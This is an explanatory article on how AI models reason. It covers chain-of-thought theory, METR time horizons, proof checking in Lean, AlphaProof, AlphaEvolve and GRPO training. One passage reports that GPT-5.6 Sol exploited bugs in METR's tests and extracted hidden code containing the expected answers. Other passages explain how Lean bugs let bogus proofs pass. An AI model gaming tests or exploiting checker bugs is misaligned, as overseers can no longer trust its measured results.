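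Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the length of its chain. For a question of $n$ tokens, they considered chains whose length grows with log $n$, with $n$, or with some power of $n$, such as $n^2$. If $n$ is 1,000, these lengths are very roughly ten, a thousand and a million tokens. Logarithmic chains add little, while linear chains help with inherently sequential problems. With polynomially many steps, a certain type of transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

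The transformer can solve every problem in P because it can imitate a computer. At each step it writes down what the computer stores and where it moves next, and looks back through the text to find what a memory location now contains. It cannot solve problems outside P because an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time per token.

This theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Also, if P does not equal NP, P excludes some problems that matter for reasoning, such as deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length. No transformer could then solve every case of that problem with a chain of polynomial length.

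Theorists have proved both limits, TC⁰ for a single pass and P for long chains, but they have not proved that P is larger than TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, from August 2026, still describes this as something people believe. If P were no larger than TC⁰, circuits of fixed depth could solve every problem in P, including the one about the cups. Circuit theorists are making progress, but on much simpler circuits. In August, Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* that threshold circuits with two layers need close to $n^3$ connections to compute a particular function.

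No such assumption is needed to prove that written steps help if the network's internal numbers have a fixed number of digits. Li and colleagues show that such a network, when it answers without written steps, is limited to a smaller class called AC⁰. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that circuits in this class cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

A model can also reason in steps without putting them into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses "looped" transformers, which run their internal state through the same layers several times before writing anything. It cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations. The added power comes from each pass building on the one before, so sampling many separate answers in parallel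 does not provide it.

### Gains from longer reasoning

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used for reasoning. Each doubling of computing power added about the same number of points, so each further point required a larger increase than the last. Accuracy must also level off eventually, because once a chain of reasoning contains every step a problem needs, more text mostly adds chances for error.

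Newer models need written steps for fewer problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra's Silent Reasoning Is Rattling OpenAI's Own Safety Team* puts its score at around 83% with no chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes testing the model on 37 sets of tasks that it had to answer immediately. The model got 77% of competition mathematics problems right, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and made no mistakes on questions that chained up to ten lookups. But it solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are like sudokus with arithmetic. People usually solve both through a long series of deductions.

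The same tests included a way to add text without adding reasoning. The researchers put the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on after the question and again asked for an immediate answer. This changed Astra's accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Numbers added | Competition mathematics | Numerical test of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 | −14.2 |
| 50 | +6.5 | −12.3 |
| 100 | +9.5 | −10.4 |
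| 500 | +12.4 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | −7.5 |

The numbers contain no information about the problem. They give the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel, but no more sequential passes, because they are all in the input from the start. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may therefore come from the extra positions, whatever the chain contains. On mathematics, the benefit of adding numbers stopped growing at about 500, and on the scheming test even ten made results worse.

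### How errors compound

Longer chains also give a model more opportunities to make a mistake. If every step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the answer, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. The chances are even when

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, so even at 99.9% a model would finish it without an error only 36% of the time.

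The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this kind of arithmetic to argue that models that write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. But the arithmetic holds only if wrong steps are never corrected, and reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps and corrects 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps remain wrong. The length at which it has even odds of leaving no error uncorrected then rises from 69 steps to 693.

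Checking can also introduce errors, because the model may "correct" a step that was right. If it spoils one correct step in 200, a chain of only about 116 steps has even odds of being entirely correct, and at about one in 110 the checking gains nothing. The model is also unlikely to notice an error that comes from a misconception, since it will probably make the same mistake when it checks. A test suite or a proof assistant can catch such errors because it does not depend on the misconception.

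### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before AI agents usually fail at it. An agent here is a model with tools, such as the ability to run code, that works on a task over many steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

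$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

The horizon tests the compounding model. If errors struck at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, all six attempts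 at a task would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. So GPT-5 failed mostly because it could not do particular tasks, not because random slips accumulated.

Horizons have grown very quickly. The values below for the two oldest models come from an emptysqua.re review of METR's original paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the values for the two Opus models, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the one for Mythos Preview. The last value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

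| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its old tasks. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original data.

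The rate of growth is better established than the time horizons themselves. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The task set used for that estimate had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

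A tenfold increase in time horizon can also represent different gains in ability, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and in one case extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

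A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. METR itself describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. He calculated that at 80% success the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated METR horizons from a general index of AI capabilities, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Some of it is also to be expected, because METR's human times are for people new to a project. A researcher who knows the project might do the same work in a fraction of the time, which makes the horizon shorter even if the model performs equally well.

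The November update added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Even on the original tasks, a horizon of a week does not mean that a model is as good as a professional at week-long tasks, since the model fails half of them and METR excluded people's failed attempts when calculating how long tasks take humans.

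Horizons also give a rough idea of how much written steps contribute. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it answers without written steps, up from 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. With written steps and tools, Astra's horizon is about a working week on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks are very different, so the ratio between these horizons means little. The shorter estimate is also shaky. Astra did so well on the tests that the researchers added ten hypothetical harder ones and assumed it would score zero on them. Without those ten, the best fit was two and a half hours.

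### Whether the written steps do the work

A model may write a chain of thought and still not use it to reach the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied this in small models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores only the final answer. They cut off a chain of $T$ tokens after each token $k$ and made the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability after the full chain, the causal importance of the reasoning is

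$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A value near zero means that the model would have given nearly the same answer with hardly any of the chain.

They also measured whether the reasoning was sufficient on its own. They removed the answer from the chain and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out from the rest, once with the question and once without. The chain counted as sufficient if the two answers matched. The test is lenient, since a chain can pass with some steps missing.

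The main experiments trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems. Training generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On geometry problems, the model wrote out slopes and equations and used them. On a task involving a series of changes to a grid of numbers, it became more accurate, but its chains turned into vague plans that never showed the grid after each change.

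Yu and colleagues conclude that on tasks with causal importance near zero, the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to write. The measure alone cannot quite show this, because it is an average over the whole chain and would also be low if only the first few tokens affected the answer. They got more convincing evidence by training the model on the same tasks to answer directly, with no chain. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, it did about as well as with a chain, and on average slightly better. On the other tasks, training with a chain led to accuracy 18 percentage points higher.

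Written steps improved the model's answers only on some tasks. This fits the theory, in which a chain is necessary only if the network cannot find the answer in one pass. It also means that the length of a chain is poor evidence of how much reasoning a problem took.

But a model may ignore its chain because it has not learned to write a useful one. On eight tasks where both measures were close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on explanations by o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, with the final answers left out. After the same reward training, accuracy reached about 50–63% with the larger sets of explanations, compared with about 30% without any. Causal importance rose from about 0.05 to 0.4 with as few as 64 explanations. Rewarding importance and sufficiency directly, without o3-mini, also increased both, but accuracy stayed about the same.

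## Searching many candidate answers and checking them

A chain of thought is a single attempt at a problem, and a model that fails once may succeed on another try. Because the program normally picks tokens at random, running it a thousand times on one question produces mostly different attempts. This is only useful if someone or something can identify which attempts are right.

Many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes two dozen trial divisions, but checking them takes only one multiplication. A sudoku that took an hour to solve takes a minute or two to check. With a good checker, a model that is only occasionally right can still solve a problem by trying many answers and keeping one that passes.

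### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability that at least one is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a probability $p$ = 0.001 of being right, a thousand attempts include a right answer 63% of the time, and five thousand include one 99% of the time. Someone who asked the model only once would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

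The formula applies to a single problem, and using it with an average success rate over many problems can give misleading results. Suppose a model has a 0.002 chance of solving each problem in one half of a benchmark and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is also 0.001, but with a thousand attempts per problem it would solve only 43% of the benchmark, and it could not solve more than half with any number of attempts.

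These figures assume a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of 100,000 attempts at $p = 0.001$, about 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The checker accepts the 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. A million attempts would produce ten times as many accepted answers, and still only 9% of them would be right. In general, if the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$, the share of accepted answers that are right is

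$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

| Chance that an attempt is right | Checker accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

A checker that works well on easy problems can be useless on problems the model almost never solves, because most of the answers it accepts can be wrong. Adding a second checker helps if the two make unrelated mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's answers is correct, and each checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Requiring both checkers to accept an answer would let through only one wrong answer in 10,000, raising the share of accepted answers that are correct from 9% to 91%. In practice, a wrong answer that passes one checker is often more likely to pass another.

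Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied generating many candidate answers and checking them, using two sets of programming exercises whose tests miss some errors. Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when weaker models had written them. A weaker model could not match the accuracy of a strong enough model's single attempt, no matter how many attempts it made. If wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

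More attempts can make the results worse. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt at half the exercises, and is never right on the other half. The checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, and the program stops at the first accepted answer. After ten attempts, the program has an accepted answer to practically every exercise the model can do, and 99% of those answers are right. Another ninety attempts would therefore add almost no right answers. On the exercises the model can't do, they would raise the chance of ending up with a wrong answer from 10% to 63%.

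### Votes, judges and tests

Majority voting needs no checker, because the program returns the most common answer. It works like the vote among writers that a low temperature produces, and it also fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) examined 10,000 answers to each of a selection of mathematics problems. On many of the problems, right answers appeared, but too rarely to win the vote. At $p = 0.001$ there would be about ten right answers in 10,000, and any mistake the model made more than ten times would beat them. Voting also requires answers that a program can count, such as numbers, which makes it hard to use for proofs, because two correct proofs are almost never the same word for word.

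A learned judge, which is a model that grades answers, can grade essays, plans and proofs in ordinary English, for which there may be no other automatic check. But it has usually learned from much the same text as the model it grades, so the two may share misconceptions. Search makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because the highest-scoring answer out of 10,000 may be excellent or may have a flaw that the judge misses. A flawed answer is more likely to score highest when right answers are rarer.

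A test suite runs a program and compares the output with the correct result, so it doesn't matter how convincing the code looks. But the tests may leave out a case. For example, suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 as the largest so far and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number. The program passes every test in which the list contains a positive number, but for a list of −3 and −5 it returns 0. *Large Language Monkeys* notes that tests can also reject correct programs, and that they are less thorough than proof checkers. A proof that the program works would have to cover every possible list, including those with only negative numbers.

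### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant that accepted Claude's proof about the zeta function. To use it, a person or a model states the theorem in Lean's formal language, then gives a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Suppose the theorem is that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The induction tactic splits this into two goals. The first is to prove the theorem for $n = 0$, which is immediate. The second is to prove that if it holds for some $n$, it also holds for $n + 1$. The next odd number is $2n + 1$, so a tactic for algebra can finish the proof by confirming that $n^2 + 2n + 1 = (n+1)^2$.

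Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so Lean makes them build a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument. A much smaller program called the kernel then checks every inference in it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in a talk titled *Lean*. To prove that 3 is odd, you have to supply a whole number $k$ for which 3 = 2$k$ + 1. If you supply 2, the kernel rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. The kernel applies the same check whether the 2 came from a person, a tactic or a language model. A search program can therefore let a model guess freely, since a bad guess wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

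### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for Lean proofs much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves. The position is the list of remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and AlphaProof wins when no goals are left. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company tested AlphaProof on that year's Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students.

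People first translated the six problems into Lean, the formal language AlphaProof uses. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so the system generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each one. For each goal, a language model proposed tactics, and Lean either rejected a tactic or returned the goals that remained. Lean checks whether a step is legal but not whether it is useful, so a neural network estimated which positions were close to a finished proof, and the search used most of its computing power on those. According to *DeepMind's latest*, a 2025 article by Jacek Krywko, the system also received a penalty for every step, which favoured short proofs.

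Unlike a chess move, a tactic can split a goal into several that all need proofs, as induction does. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by team member Julian Schrittwieser, reports that AlphaProof scores such a split by its hardest part. Otherwise, the search could waste time on a split with one trivial part and one impossible part.

The network learned to make these choices from its own earlier proofs. Another model had translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million statements. A bad translation did little harm, because it was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variants of the hardest problems and trained on those it proved, until it could solve the original.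 For example, a variant of a problem about all whole numbers might cover only the even ones.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Comparing these scores with the students' favors the systems, because the students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems.

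A year later, several AI systems reached the gold standard. One came from the startup Harmonic, which relies on Lean, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so AI systems could find proofs at this level without searching in Lean.

### What Lean cannot rule out

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what was intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ above 2. If someone formalizing it left out the word "positive", the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A search program would soon find this counterexample to the formal statement, and Lean would correctly accept it.

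Mistakes in formal statements occur in practice. *h1* (2026) reports eight results that an AI prover obtained on collections of open problems, two of them only after someone had corrected the formal statements. There may also be several reasonable ways to formalize a problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 conjectures in Lean, and where an existing library offered more than one version of a problem, a team member had to pick the most representative one. One well-known problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Mathematicians know only that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A system can't prove or disprove a question, so the team replaced this one with three conjectures, one for each possible answer.

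Bugs are another risk. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug in Lean that the security company reported in September 2026. Lean can work out what a program returns by reasoning from its definition or by compiling and running it. The two methods could disagree about one function, which cuts a piece out of a text. When asked for a piece that started extremely far beyond the end of the text, the function should return nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Using both methods, the researchers proved that a piece of text was both empty and not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

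The kernel had worked correctly. The trick relied on the command native_decide, which runs compiled code and adds the result as an extra axiom, so accepting the proof requires trusting the compiler too. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the extra axiom appeared in that list. Careful checkers forbid the command. In one comparison in *h1*, forbidding it disqualified 35 previously accepted proofs, though some or all may have been correct.

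The kernel has also had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted because of an error in the kernel. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The developers pushed a fix an hour after another researcher reported the bug, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian that quotes them.

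People have written independent versions of the kernel, partly because a bug in one will often be absent from another. One of these, nanoda, did not have the Collatz bug, but according to Lean's 2026 release notes, a single proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. Lean's developers report that nanoda also accepted a bogus proof that exploited a later kernel bug. A mathematician would be very unlikely to write a proof that depended on such a bug by accident, but a program that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever Lean accepts is much more likely to find such a proof, especially if the theorem is false and has no real proof.

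### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

For AlphaProof, people had to translate only the statements of the Olympiad problems into Lean. Translating a research proof takes far more work, because Lean needs every step and every definition. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long and draws on decades of other mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project in 2024 to formalize it, with funding until 2029. The plan for that phase was to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s and assume those for now.

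Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude formalized a complete proof in eleven days in August 2026. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could prove a theorem by assuming the statements it depended on, even if nobody had proved them yet, so dozens of agents could work at the same time. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

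The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Anthropic says the agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem they proved. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their plan that the rest of one major part would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

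Agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, but their checks could be wrong. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued about a case without computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. The mistake could have wasted a lot of work, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma.

After the run, the team rebuilt the whole proof as a single project and confirmed that it rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the bug found by Trail of Bits doesn't affect it. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and nanoda also accepted the proof. People can therefore know that the theorem holds without reading the proof's 13 million lines. Even if the agents had defined an intermediate concept oddly, the proof would still end in the right statement.

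The definitions matter more to anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate results. Claude proved several famous theorems only in the special cases needed for the argument. The proof is also hard to read and maintain, and moving it to a newer version of Lean required individual repairs to 5,672 files. Buzzard called the result extraordinary, but it doesn't replace the project he is leading, which aims to produce general results that people can read and build on.

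*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes another system, which formalized all seven target theorems from two recent papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in about 27,000 lines. Formalization extends search to mathematics that people would struggle to check. After a large prize was announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people submitted 621 incorrect proofs in the first year, and someone had to find the error in each. A model can produce that many in an afternoon. If it can also translate them into Lean, experts only need to look at the ones that pass Lean's check.

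### AlphaEvolve

Outside mathematics, there is often no theorem to prove, but a program may still be able to score an answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses such scores to search for better computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person starts by supplying instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program the system proposes. The search then repeats these steps:

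1. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and later prompts draw on them.

If a search always built on the current best program, it could get stuck on a design that no small change improves. AlphaEvolve therefore also keeps programs that differ in other ways, such as length, or develops several populations of programs separately.

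When each attempt can build on earlier successes, the attempts are not independent, so the formula for pass@k doesn't apply. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a new method for multiplying matrices, found through 15 successive changes to the code. If the model had a one in a hundred chance of proposing each change, it would propose all 15 at once one time in 10³⁰. Proposing them one at a time would take about 1,500 attempts, as long as each change improved the score enough to be kept. A checker that only accepts or rejects finished answers can't identify partial improvements for the search to build on.

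Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. A program can check this arrangement in a fraction of a second by comparing all 175,528 pairs of spheres.

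Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own systems. It found a better rule for assigning work to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also found a new way of dividing up large matrix multiplications that made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that this code took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in two days the system found better rules for managing fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own figures, and they concern quantities that computers can measure precisely, such as running time.

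*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, which can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw the results. For instance, if an evaluator for the sphere problem allowed small rounding errors, the search might fit in an extra sphere by letting many spheres overlap slightly.

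### Where search fails

Search cannot help if the model has almost no chance of producing a right answer. At $p = 10^{-12}$, a billion attempts would have about a one in a thousand chance of producing one. No model could have written all 13 million lines of the Fermat proof at once, however many times it tried. Claude succeeded because it could divide the proof into thousands of theorems and prove each one. It could divide the proof this way largely because Wiles and others had already published the argument. For an unsolved problem, the system also has to find the intermediate statements, and Lean can confirm that a statement is true but not that it will help prove the final result.

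Other questions have no reliable checker. If a system proposed a thousand new drugs, someone would have to test them on patients, which is slow, expensive and sometimes inconclusive. A model trained to judge answers could rank the drugs, but its ranking would be another prediction from published text.

Even in mathematics, a proof assistant doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean, one such assistant, will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting. A program could produce a huge number of theorems like that, and people would still have to decide which ones were worth reading.

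## Training on the model's own checked solutions

Searching does not change the model, so if it needs a thousand attempts to solve one problem, it will need about a thousand more to solve a similar one. Developers can reduce the number of attempts needed by training the model on those that a checker accepted, so that it writes similar answers more often. When the checker is automatic, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In each round, the model, as updated in the previous round, writes several answers to each problem in a batch, and the checker scores every answer, for instance with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

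### The group-relative advantage

A right answer to a problem that the model always solves teaches it nothing, while a right answer to one that it almost never solves is worth a lot. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) takes this into account by comparing each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. If a group of $G$ answers gets the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

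$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. In its simplest form, the adjustment to the parameters is then proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

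where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y_i$ to problem $x$. Each gradient is the direction that would make one answer more likely, and the advantage determines how far to go in that direction, or in the opposite one.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
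| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the parameters. (The program adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this affects exactly the problems the model could learn most from. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a right answer.

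GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model, and it usually includes a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a chain of thought contains unnecessary steps but ends in the right answer, those steps become more likely too.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first large-scale applications of reward training to reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It applied GRPO to a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The model received one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections.

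Each training step used 32 problems and 16 answers to each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both are well above the average for human contestants. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length, and the model increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. At one stage of training, it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often while reconsidering a step.

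The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model that DeepSeek notes had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek fixed this in the released model, R1, with thousands of example solutions and further rounds of training. These made R1 much better at following instructions, but its AIME score was only 79.8%.

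Other developers soon followed GRPO with DAPO, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and samples more problems to replace them. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model with help from a copy that has already been through reward training. When the current model confidently picks a token to which the copy gives a low probability, the copy picks a replacement.

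### Self-play

AlphaZero shows how much a program can improve through a loop of this kind when the rules of a game provide the check. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. Before each move, a search uses these estimates to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After the game, the training program adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the result of the game. The improved network makes later searches better. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in this way, started with random moves. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

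Self-play also avoids groups with no signal. The program always plays an opponent about as strong as itself, so it keeps both winning and losing, however good it gets. By contrast, a model trained on a fixed list of mathematics problems eventually solves the easy ones every time and may never solve the hard ones.

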